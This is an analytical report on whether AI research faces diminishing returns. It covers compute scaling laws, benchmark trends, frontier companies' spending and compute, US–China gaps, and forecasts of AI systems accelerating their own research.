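Productivity here covers everything else that affects output. The exponents come from US statistics on research organisations, where pay makes up about 80 per cent of value added. According to the formula, doubling compute raises output by 15 per cent, and doubling the number of researchers raises it by 74 per cent. This helps explain why the number of AI papers and patents doubled only about every ten years, even though available computing power doubled about every two.

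Benchmark results improved much faster. Douglas and Verstyuk built an index from more than 8,000 combinations of tasks and datasets, and it doubled every two and a half to three years. They suggest that AI's share of all computing power has been rising, a rise their data don't capture. Nvidia's revenue equalled 1 per cent of US investment in computer equipment in 2001 and 18 per cent in 2022.

The formula can't show whether research as a whole has diminishing returns, because it assumes that its exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs always doubles the output. The exponent for compute also looks too low for today's AI companies. An exponent of 0.64 would match compute's share of OpenAI's research budget in 2024, and doubling compute would then raise output by 56 per cent. The study's most useful lesson is that, for the same inputs, growth is three to four times as fast if progress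 is measured by benchmark results instead of papers.

### Smaller gains on a test with a maximum score

Benchmarks can also make progress seem to have slowed when it hasn't. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that AI research has diminishing returns, with companies paying more and more for smaller gains. He compares spending with scores on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from dozens of school and university subjects. Yearly spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU shrank from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 points in 2025.

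MMLU scores can't exceed 100 per cent, so the successor to a model that answers 88 per cent of the questions correctly can't gain another 16.1 points. Gains have to shrink as scores approach the maximum, whether research is becoming harder or easier.

Two advances that differ greatly in points gained can be about equally large when measured by the percentage reduction in wrong answers. Suppose one model raises the best score from 44 to 60.1 per cent, and a later model raises it from 88 to 91.6 per cent. The first gains 16.1 points and the second only 3.6. But the first reduces the share of wrong answers from 56 to 39.9 per cent, or by 29 per cent, and the second reduces it from 12 to 8.4 per cent, or by 30 per cent. This measure also has limits, since the last few questions may be unusually hard or have wrong official answers.

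MMLU is more informative when researchers ask how much compute a given score requires. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, scored much higher on it than GPT-3, released in 2020, with about the same training compute. Ho calculates from this comparison that efficiency grew twofold to fivefold a year.

Progress has also continued on scales without a fixed maximum. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. They estimate that raising the index by 16 points takes roughly twelve times as much effective compute.

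The spending figures come mainly from PitchBook and CB Insights, which track private investment rather than research spending. El Louadi doesn't adjust them for changes in prices.

The same figures can also suggest the opposite, that returns are extraordinarily high, but that conclusion isn't credible either. Spending grew 4.8-fold in five years. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, it grew 243-fold over the same period, and dividing its growth rate by that of spending gives an r of 3.5. This calculation uses investment in place of research effort and leaves out the gains that came from larger training runs.

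## What more computing power buys, and whether the biggest spenders lead

A company can make its models more capable without discovering anything new by training them with more compute. The results are fairly predictable, but each further gain of the same size takes several times as much compute as the last.

### Equal gains need equal multiples

A scaling law describes how a model's error falls as developers train it with more compute. For language models, the error usually measures how badly a model predicts the next word of a text. In its simplest form, the law is:

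error = k × compute^(−a)

The constants k and a depend on the kind of model and data. OpenAI researchers measured the relationship in 2020 and found that a was about 0.05. At that value, doubling the compute cuts the error by 3.4 per cent, because 2^(−0.05) is 0.966. The next doubling cuts it by another 3.4 per cent but takes twice as much additional compute. Halving the error takes 20 doublings, or about a million times as much compute. Later versions of the law add a minimum that the error can't fall below, because nobody can predict every word that people write.

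Small reductions in this error can greatly improve what a model can do, so the ECI is a better guide to what compute buys. Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores of many models with their training compute and found a slope of about 6.5 points per natural-log unit:

gain in points = 6.5 × ln(factor by which compute grows)

Doubling compute therefore adds 4.5 points (6.5 × 0.69), and a tenfold increase adds 15 (6.5 × 2.3). Suppose a training run costs $10 million and prices don't change. Raising the score by 15 points costs an extra $90 million, the next 15 points an extra $900 million, and the 15 after that an extra $9 billion.

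The relationship has looked close to a straight line over a huge range of compute, but the slope is uncertain. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so some of the gains across years that appear to come from compute may come from methods. Comparing models of different sizes from the same family avoids this problem. In Epoch AI's scores, the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 took about ten times as much compute as the smallest and scored 15.2 points more, almost exactly what the estimated slope predicts. The largest Llama 3.1 took about 50 times as much compute as the smallest but scored only 13.6 points more, roughly half of what the slope predicts. Scores for small models can be off by as much as ten points, so neither comparison is conclusive.

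In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso studied chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. They found that computing power explained between 49 and 94 per cent of the improvement in these fields, and that steady gains required exponentially more of it. Those percentages may overstate hardware's contribution, since methods improved over the same decades. For a long time, much of the extra computing power in these fields came from chips getting cheaper. AI companies want their computing power to grow much faster than chips get cheaper, so they have to spend more.

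### Cheaper chips and bigger budgets

A company can buy more compute when its budget grows or when each dollar buys more. AI chips have become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The table combines this rate with the slope of 6.5.

| Yearly change in budget | Yearly growth in compute | ECI points a year from compute alone |
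|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3-fold | 1.7 |
| 70 per cent increase | 2.2-fold | 5.2 |
| Threefold increase | 3.9-fold | 8.8 |
| 7.7-fold increase | 10-fold | 15 |

A company with a flat budget gets 1.7 points a year from better chips. To gain more than that at a steady pace, the company must raise its budget by the same percentage every year. Hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres, have been raising their capital expenditure by about 70 per cent a year. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

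These figures exclude better algorithms, which add about 7 points to every row if they triple efficiency every year. A company with a flat budget couldn't count on that for long, because its research effort would grow more slowly too.

When supply was tight in the first months of 2026, the price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 per cent. Companies that rented chips had to spend that much more to keep the same amount of computing power. Companies that own their chips are less exposed to such increases. Chips last for several years, so a company that buys the same number every year keeps adding to its stock until the old ones wear out.

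### How fast models have improved

According to Epoch AI, the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by about 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. The best score among non-reasoning models rose by about 6 points a year between March 2023 and February 2025.

Epoch AI fitted its 14-point trend to models released up to June 2026. The trend line reaches 165.8 points when extended to mid-September, almost the same as the 166 points of GPT-6 Astra, which then led the index. The faster pace had therefore continued for two years, but there was no sign that progress in the best public models was speeding up again.

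METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or computer security. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

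The longest time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Its growth also sped up, though by less than the ECI's. Epoch AI estimates that growth has been 40 per cent faster since October 2024, which would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures of capability and found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three: the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. Progress continued at its old pace on the fourth, WeirdML, which gives models unusual machine-learning problems with only five attempts and no outside tools. Developers haven't concentrated on this kind of work, which may explain the difference, but there was also only about a year of earlier data to compare with.

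The measures on which progress sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. That makes it easy to train models on such tasks, so progress may have been slower elsewhere. The ECI also has an arbitrary scale, which Epoch AI sets so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A ten-point gain at the top of the scale isn't necessarily as useful as one lower down.

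A more immediate problem with METR's measure is that its tasks are no longer hard enough for the best models. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours, METR (2026) had timed people on only five and estimated how long the others would take.

### New methods or bigger training runs?

Larger training runs don't explain the speed-up well. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 12 points more than GPT-4.5, released that February. By the slope of 6.5, gaining those points from compute alone would have taken almost seven times as much compute. Yet OpenAI very likely used less to train GPT-5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

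The difference came from post-training. Most developers once used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models made post-training so productive that developers could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now needs $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. These figures are rough, and the saving depends on the benchmark.

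Scaling up post-training also took unusually little extra compute at first. If a developer starts with 100 units of compute for pre-training and one for post-training, tripling the post-training adds only 2 per cent to the total. After four triplings, post-training takes 81 units, and a fifth nearly doubles the compute for the whole run. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months, and at that rate it would catch up with pre-training in eight months. Epoch AI therefore expected developers to return to larger training runs. The ECI kept rising at the same pace for at least another year, but companies reveal too little about their training runs to show whether larger ones were the reason.

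Bigger budgets still helped produce the new methods. OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to almost double in 2025, to about $9 billion. GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final training run was smaller.

Progress before reasoning models casts some doubt on the usual estimates. If efficiency had tripled every year, the best models should have gained about 7 points a year without any additional compute. They gained 6 a year, even though GPT-4.5 used more compute than GPT-4. Either the slope of 6.5 is too steep for the largest models, or much of the efficiency gain went into making smaller models cheaper rather than improving the best ones.

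More direct evidence comes from Anthropic over the past year. METR's researchers studied the company for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, with access to internal test results, data on training compute and about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they estimated Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace on well-defined tasks. The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason, and tentatively attributed most of the current acceleration to help from AI itself.

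The size of this speed-up is uncertain. METR compared progress since October 2025 with the previous year and a half, using Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main result as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that its evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

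On Epoch AI's public scale, the score of Anthropic's best released model rose by about 13 points a year between February 2024 and September 2025, and by about 18 points in the following year. That is roughly 1.4 times as fast, towards the lower end of METR's estimates, though METR also saw data on unreleased models.

### How long spending can keep growing

Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, which Epoch AI puts at almost 1 per cent of the world's economic output and 3 per cent of America's. If it kept growing by 70 per cent a year, it would exceed $8 trillion in 2030, or roughly 8 per cent of today's world output.

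The leading laboratories can increase their computing power faster than the rest of the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. OpenAI and Anthropic used about 15 to 20 per cent of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. In an example from Epoch AI, they start with 20 per cent and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's total triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the total supply. Even with better chips, quadrupling that supply every year would require capital expenditure to more than double annually. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

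Supply is already growing more slowly than that. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

The companies paying for the data centres are also running out of spare income. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. To keep expanding after that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares, so growth would depend more on what lenders and investors expect from AI.

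Anthropic's purchase commitments total $895 billion, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter 2026 rate, which shows how much the industry is counting on growth. The commitments could be affordable if revenue keeps growing quickly. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026. In August, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth in frontier compute. But a company that has promised to buy years of compute can't easily cut its costs if customers stop spending more.

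Construction could become a limit before money does. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, and the company forecast a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion up front, so expanding to 12 gigawatts would cost nearly $400 billion, most of it paid by the companies that rent data centres to OpenAI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

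### Progress if compute growth slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much a slowdown in compute would delay progress on METR's measure. In their model, a model's time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve only as fast as experimental compute allows:

growth in time horizon = b × (growth in training compute + r × growth in experimental compute)

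Here b is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute, and r is the returns to research. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, the time horizon grows at a rate proportional to that rate. Halving the growth rate of compute would then lengthen a seven-month doubling time to 14 months.

To check the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared different sizes of Llama 3.1 and of Qwen 2.5, which is made by the Chinese company Alibaba. They estimated b at about 0.45, which means that training with ten times as much compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The relationship was nearly constant over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, though it weakened somewhat for the largest models.

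OpenAI's spending projections from 2025 imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. In a forecast based on those projections, models would be able to complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, four years later than if the old trend continued. An 80 per cent success rate on such tasks would be delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. If the weaker effect in large models is real, the delay for week-long tasks increases from two years to seven.

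These delays depend on the assumption that algorithms can't improve faster without more experiments. If human researchers are added to the model, halving compute growth reduces time-horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. But the model leaves out the possibility that AI systems could do enough research to make up for scarce compute. METR was more optimistic in its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It expected compute limits to slow progress somewhat, but also expected companies to respond by investing more in better algorithms. The projected dates are based on a trend from 2019 to 2025, so they may be too late if the faster recent pace continues.

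### Compute and model rankings

If compute alone determined how good a model is, the companies with the most compute would have the best models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five leading American-owned developers used at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. The table compares these estimates with each developer's best ECI score by mid-August 2026, a later date because new chips take months to lead to new models. The last column shows how long before each model's release another model first reached the same score.

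| Developer | Compute, thousand H100s | 90 per cent range | Best ECI score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | 162 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | 157 | 5 |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | 162 | 0 |
| Meta | 996 | 606–1,638 | 155 | 6 |
| xAI, part of SpaceX | 615 | 551–700 | 156 | 6 |

Several of these companies have released newer models since. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra topped the index, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI also tested six models, including these two, on tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

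OpenAI had less than three times as much compute as xAI. The slope of 6.5 predicts a gap of about 7 points between them, or half a year of progress at the recent pace. The actual gap was between 5 and 6 points. But compute doesn't explain the order of the companies in between. Anthropic matched OpenAI with about two-thirds as much compute, while Google was 5 points behind Anthropic despite having about a third more compute than Anthropic did.

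The biggest owner of computing power isn't necessarily the biggest user. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, but Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind uses less than half of that share. Google uses much of the rest to serve cloud customers or to select what people see on its other services. OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 to serve around a billion users, so its lead in computing power for research is smaller than its total suggests.

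Anthropic is the clearest case of a company doing well with less money. In both 2024 and 2025, it spent a little over 40 per cent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented this as responsible, while OpenAI told investors that its much larger supply of compute was an advantage, according to Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. Axios reported that by April 2026 investors had become less keen on OpenAI's shares, partly because of its heavy spending.

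Anthropic then needed far more compute to serve its customers. Its yearly revenue rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and it agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for the whole of xAI's first large data centre and part of its second. By the third quarter, it was spending on compute at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, not far below OpenAI's plan for 2026. Much of this spending came after Anthropic's success, so the figures for late 2026 alone would overstate how much spending contributed to that success. xAI rented out chips that it could have used for its own research.

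Meta provides better evidence that a company can buy progress. Its best model in April 2025, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 133 in Epoch AI's data, almost 12 points below the leader. Over the following year, Meta spent heavily on compute and hired researchers from its rivals. Its Muse Spark model, released in April 2026, scored 153, which cut the gap to 6 points. But Meta was catching up using methods that others had already shown to work. It also added compute and researchers at the same time, so its progress doesn't show how much either achieved alone.

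### The United States, China and Europe

Chinese developers are closer to the frontier than their resources would suggest. The table uses the same ECI data as the comparison of American companies and adds Mistral, a French developer.

| Developer | Best model by mid-August 2026 | ECI score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, China | Kimi K3 | 157 | 4 |
| Alibaba, China | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156 | 5 |
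| DeepSeek, China | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155 | 6 |
| Z.ai, China | GLM-5.2 | 152 | 7 |
| MiniMax, China | MiniMax-M3 | 148 | 10 |
| Mistral, France | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 143 | 16 |

Kimi K3 scored about as well as Google's best model at the time and slightly better than Meta's and xAI's, though these differences are within the margin of error. An American company owns Google DeepMind and pays for its compute, but Epoch AI counts it as British in some of its data because its headquarters are in London. Counting it that way makes Europe look much stronger.

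Nobody has published comparable estimates of how much compute the Chinese developers use, but the available figures suggest they use far less than American developers. Z.ai spent less than a twentieth as much on research compute in the year to June 2025 as OpenAI did in 2024. The slope of 6.5 predicts that this difference would produce a gap of about 20 points, twice the gap between their best models in June 2026. In November, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest in the world.

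The most likely reason for the small gap in results is that imitation costs less than discovery. Experiments take up most of a leader's research compute, and a follower that knows which methods worked can skip many of the experiments that failed. It can also train its models partly on the output of better ones. Waiting also reduces the compute a follower needs. If efficiency triples every year, a company four months behind needs about 30 per cent less compute to reach the same score.

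Test scores may make the gap look smaller than it is. METR suggested that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would partly explain why METR's estimate of the speed-up fell when it added Anthropic's models. Results also vary by skill. In October 2026, the best model that anyone can download, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity.

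A country willing to stay half a year behind can therefore spend far less than the leader, as long as the leader keeps releasing models and its methods keep leaking out. Overtaking the leader would cost more, because a country at the frontier has nobody to copy and has to pay for its own failed experiments.

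## Whether AI systems doing research can offset rising difficulty

A company at the frontier has nobody to copy, but it can now use AI systems to plan, program and run many of its experiments. The number of trained people grows slowly, whereas a company can run more AI systems as soon as it gets more chips.

### Buying research labour as computation

OpenAI's researchers now use coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct programs with little supervision, on a large scale. According to Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, usage by the heaviest tenth of users rose from about $1,000 a day at the beginning of summer 2026 to over $7,000 a day by the end of August. It therefore doubled about every month. If the figure is per person, $7,000 a day is $1.75 million over 250 working days, more than most researchers earn.

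Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July statement that the share of its research compute used for coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26 per cent of its AI research work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. These figures come from the companies themselves and measure how much AI labour researchers use, not what it discovers.

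AI labour can be very cheap for what it produces. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding the ten solutions cost about $2,000 in computation, at the prices it charged customers for another model. A mathematician earning $100,000 a year makes that much in about a week. The estimate leaves out the cost of training the model and the work of the people who prepared the manuscripts.

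AI labour is also getting cheaper. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. From this alone, a laboratory that spends a fifth of its research budget on AI labour would get about 32 per cent more research effort each year without spending more.

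But AI agents need the same chips that experiments run on. If they produce ideas faster than a laboratory can test them, the queue for experiments gets longer. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace experimental compute, but their results were inconclusive, so nobody knows how serious this problem is.

### When progress would sustain its own acceleration

AI research can feed back into itself. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more effort finds better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for this loop to produce a self-sustaining acceleration, one that needs no growth in outside inputs:

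returns to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

All three terms compare changes in logarithms, which are roughly percentage changes. Cunningham and colleagues use an r of 1 for the first term and the slope of 6.5 ECI points per natural-log unit for the third. The product then exceeds 1 if the second term is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent.

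Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds 4.5 points to the index. At the threshold, those 4.5 points double research effort, which eventually doubles efficiency again, so each round of improvement is as large as the last. The rounds get larger above the threshold and shrink below it.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual gain in engineers' productivity was 9 per cent per point over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. They assume that AI made little difference to productivity in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold increase is about 9 per cent per point (ln 4 / 16 = 0.087).

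At 9 per cent, the product of the three terms is 0.56. A discovery that doubles efficiency leads to another 0.56 of a doubling, then 0.32, then 0.18, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 doublings. Progress would not accelerate by itself, but extra funding would have a larger effect. Doubling the outside inputs to research would eventually make training about 4.9 times as efficient, compared with twice as efficient without the loop.

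This calculation leaves out a second loop, in which more capable models earn more revenue that companies can spend on chips and data for the next models. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a longer version of their condition but have not yet estimated it. They expect it to be slower, and investors still fund much of AI companies' spending.

### How reliable the two percentages are

The 15 per cent threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency has been growing. The table uses the same slope of 6.5 and Cunningham and colleagues' assumption that research effort triples every year.

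| Yearly gain in efficiency | r | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 0.7 | 23% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

An actual gain of 9 per cent is already enough for a self-sustaining acceleration if Ho's best guess of tenfold is right, but not quite enough if the true figure is sixfold.

Other errors would raise the threshold. The slope of 6.5 may be too steep for the largest models, and halving it would double every figure in the last column. Research effort has probably also grown more than threefold in the past year, because companies use much more AI labour. That lowers r for any given growth in efficiency.

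The fourfold gain in productivity is probably too high, because it is the staff's own estimate and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. When Anthropic used a staff survey in a risk report in February 2026, METR (2026) objected to its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that research effort depends on experiments as well as engineers' productivity. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, making engineers four times as productive raises the total by only 59 per cent, or about 3 per cent per point.

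However, 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and AI has recently become much more useful. If the first 12 of the 16 points doubled productivity and the last four doubled it again, the average would still be 9 per cent, but each of the last four would have added 17 per cent.

Controlled experiments could replace these self-reports, but they have become hard to run. METR's first trial found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers. In an update, METR (2026) described its new estimate as probably a lower bound, because some programmers avoided the study or withheld the tasks where they expected AI to help most. METR had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some from taking part.

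Cunningham and colleagues also suggest calculating the gain without surveys, by multiplying the share of the research budget that goes to AI labour by the value of one more ECI point, measured in extra running copies of the same model. Data from 2023, which may not apply to today's agents, suggest that one point is worth as much as 15 to 30 per cent more copies. To reach the 15 per cent threshold, a company would have to spend between half and all of its research budget on AI labour. No company has published this share, but they think it is still low, so by this method even 9 per cent looks too high.

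### What Anthropic's faster pace implies

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. This is better evidence because it is based on results. Lorica reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) how much more productive Anthropic's researchers must have become for overall progress to double. If growth in training compute hasn't sped up, algorithms must be improving about two to three times as fast. Algorithms depend on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments hasn't sped up, labour must increase by the square of that speed-up, or about four to nine times.

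Cotra raises this to about ten because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so after several months researchers need even more help to keep up the same pace. Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold gain from the company's internal models. The agreement is encouraging but not strong evidence, since Cotra's figure depends on guesses about how much each input matters and the staff's figure is self-reported.

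If Cotra is right, a tenfold increase in labour has only doubled the pace of progress, and even that pace will be hard to sustain. With an r of 1, research effort has to triple every year for efficiency to triple every year, and it has to grow ninefold every year to double that pace. If people and chips continue to supply a threefold increase each year, AI has to supply another threefold increase each year.

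*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion.

Anthropic's engineers added about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to infer from this how much research has sped up. If engineers once spent half their time coding, and every piece of code required a fixed amount of other work, faster coding could at most have doubled their output. An eightfold increase therefore means either that code can replace some of the other work or that much of the new code has little value. A commenter on Kwa's post described the second possibility at their own workplace, where people test many more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

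### Picking the apples within reach

A burst of AI-driven progress may not last. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare AI research to picking apples that hang at different heights. Each apple is a possible improvement, and an AI system can reach only those below a certain height. Because AI labour is abundant, it quickly picks nearly everything within reach. After that, progress depends on people who can reach higher or on a more capable model.

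Suppose a field has 1,000 improvements left to find. Its human researchers find 10 a month. AI agents find 100 a month, but they can find only 300 of the 1,000. For three months the field advances about 11 times as fast as before, then returns to its old pace. Doubling spending on agents would shorten the fast period to six weeks. The fast pace continues only if a better model brings another 300 improvements within reach every three months.

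Cunningham and colleagues give two reasons to expect such bursts. First, some improvements have a natural limit. Software that uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast. Second, automation can speed up one part of the work and leave another unchanged. If training has two equally expensive parts and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper, the total cost falls by 45 per cent, and even making that part free would cut the original total by only half. Current models fit this pattern fairly well. They generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but they rarely solve complex debugging problems.

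*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* similarly distinguishes what AI can do from how much AI labour there is. Many copies of a weak model can't replace a strong one, just as thousands of first-year computer science students couldn't do the work of a brilliant researcher. In the paper's model, if AI can perform half of all research tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises research effort only about sixfold. If it can perform 90 per cent of them, the limit is about 370-fold.

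With fixed chips and staff, progress can keep accelerating only if AI becomes able to do more tasks and also does more work per chip. The paper expresses each requirement as a rate of return that must exceed 1. It estimates 3.45 for the range of tasks, based on METR's time horizons, and 1.07 for work per chip. Both estimates are very uncertain, and both requirements were met in 49 per cent of simulations.

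On these estimates, models' reach is rising fast enough to keep up with rising difficulty, and the greater danger is that the supply of AI labour grows too slowly. The apple-picking model instead treats AI labour as abundant. The 49 per cent figure is probably too high, because the paper doesn't consider that a shortage of compute for experiments or training could slow progress. The time horizons also come mostly from software tasks with clear instructions, so models' reach in research may be growing more slowly.

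### Mathematics as a test case

Mathematics is a good test of whether a new tool can make hard discoveries possible, because mathematicians keep lists of problems they have failed to solve for decades. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. In six months, mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. That is 16 times the pace of the best earlier year, which had four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, with the help of internal Claude models.

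The earlier results looked more like easy discoveries. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős went from "open" to "solved" on a website that tracks them. In some cases, somebody had only found or checked a solution that was years old. When AI systems began solving Erdős problems in early 2026, sceptics could still say that nobody had seriously tried them. That explanation doesn't work for the Riemann hypothesis, so the models' abilities must have improved a great deal within a year.

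In djbinder's count of results on the 300 most-discussed mathematics problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This doesn't support Patel's view that AI progress in mathematics has favoured tasks such as finding counterexamples, where one example is enough to disprove a claim.

Solving problems also uses up the good ones. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) compares them to a resource being mined faster than it renews. Anyone can invent new problems, such as calculating a very distant digit of pi, but few of them would teach mathematicians anything. At the recent pace, the remaining 68 problems in the top 100 would all be solved in just over a year. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that there is little evidence so far that AI can come up with important new questions.

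Results in AI research are harder to check than formal proofs in mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof with little computing power and near certainty. To find out whether a new training method works, a company has to train models with it, and small gains are hard to tell from chance. AI agents that propose a thousand ideas may therefore need a thousand experiments to test them, and the most important experiments could be too expensive to run.

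Patel believes AI research suits today's models better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a proof that explains little is of limited use to them. AI companies mainly want methods that work, and a system can find these by tirelessly combining known ideas, without new theory. Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier from ideas that already existed.

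Google's training run for the larger version of the original transformer would cost about $1,300 at $2 per chip-hour. AI agents could test a great many ideas at that price. But the transformer's advantage was much greater in large models, and a company with thousands of promising results from small experiments would still have to choose which ideas to test at scale.

AI could also speed up work that computers can check while other work continues at its old pace. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than a general acceleration. Research funding would then bring rapid progress in mathematics and programming, but much less in fields where success is harder to measure.

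### Forecasts of automated AI research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made an influential case for acceleration in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assume that AI can do all AI research, so each doubling of software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Progress then accelerates if r, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, is above 1, and they argue that it could well be. Published estimates of r for language models fall on both sides of 1, and the argument is weaker if research also needs more experiments than a fixed number of chips can run.

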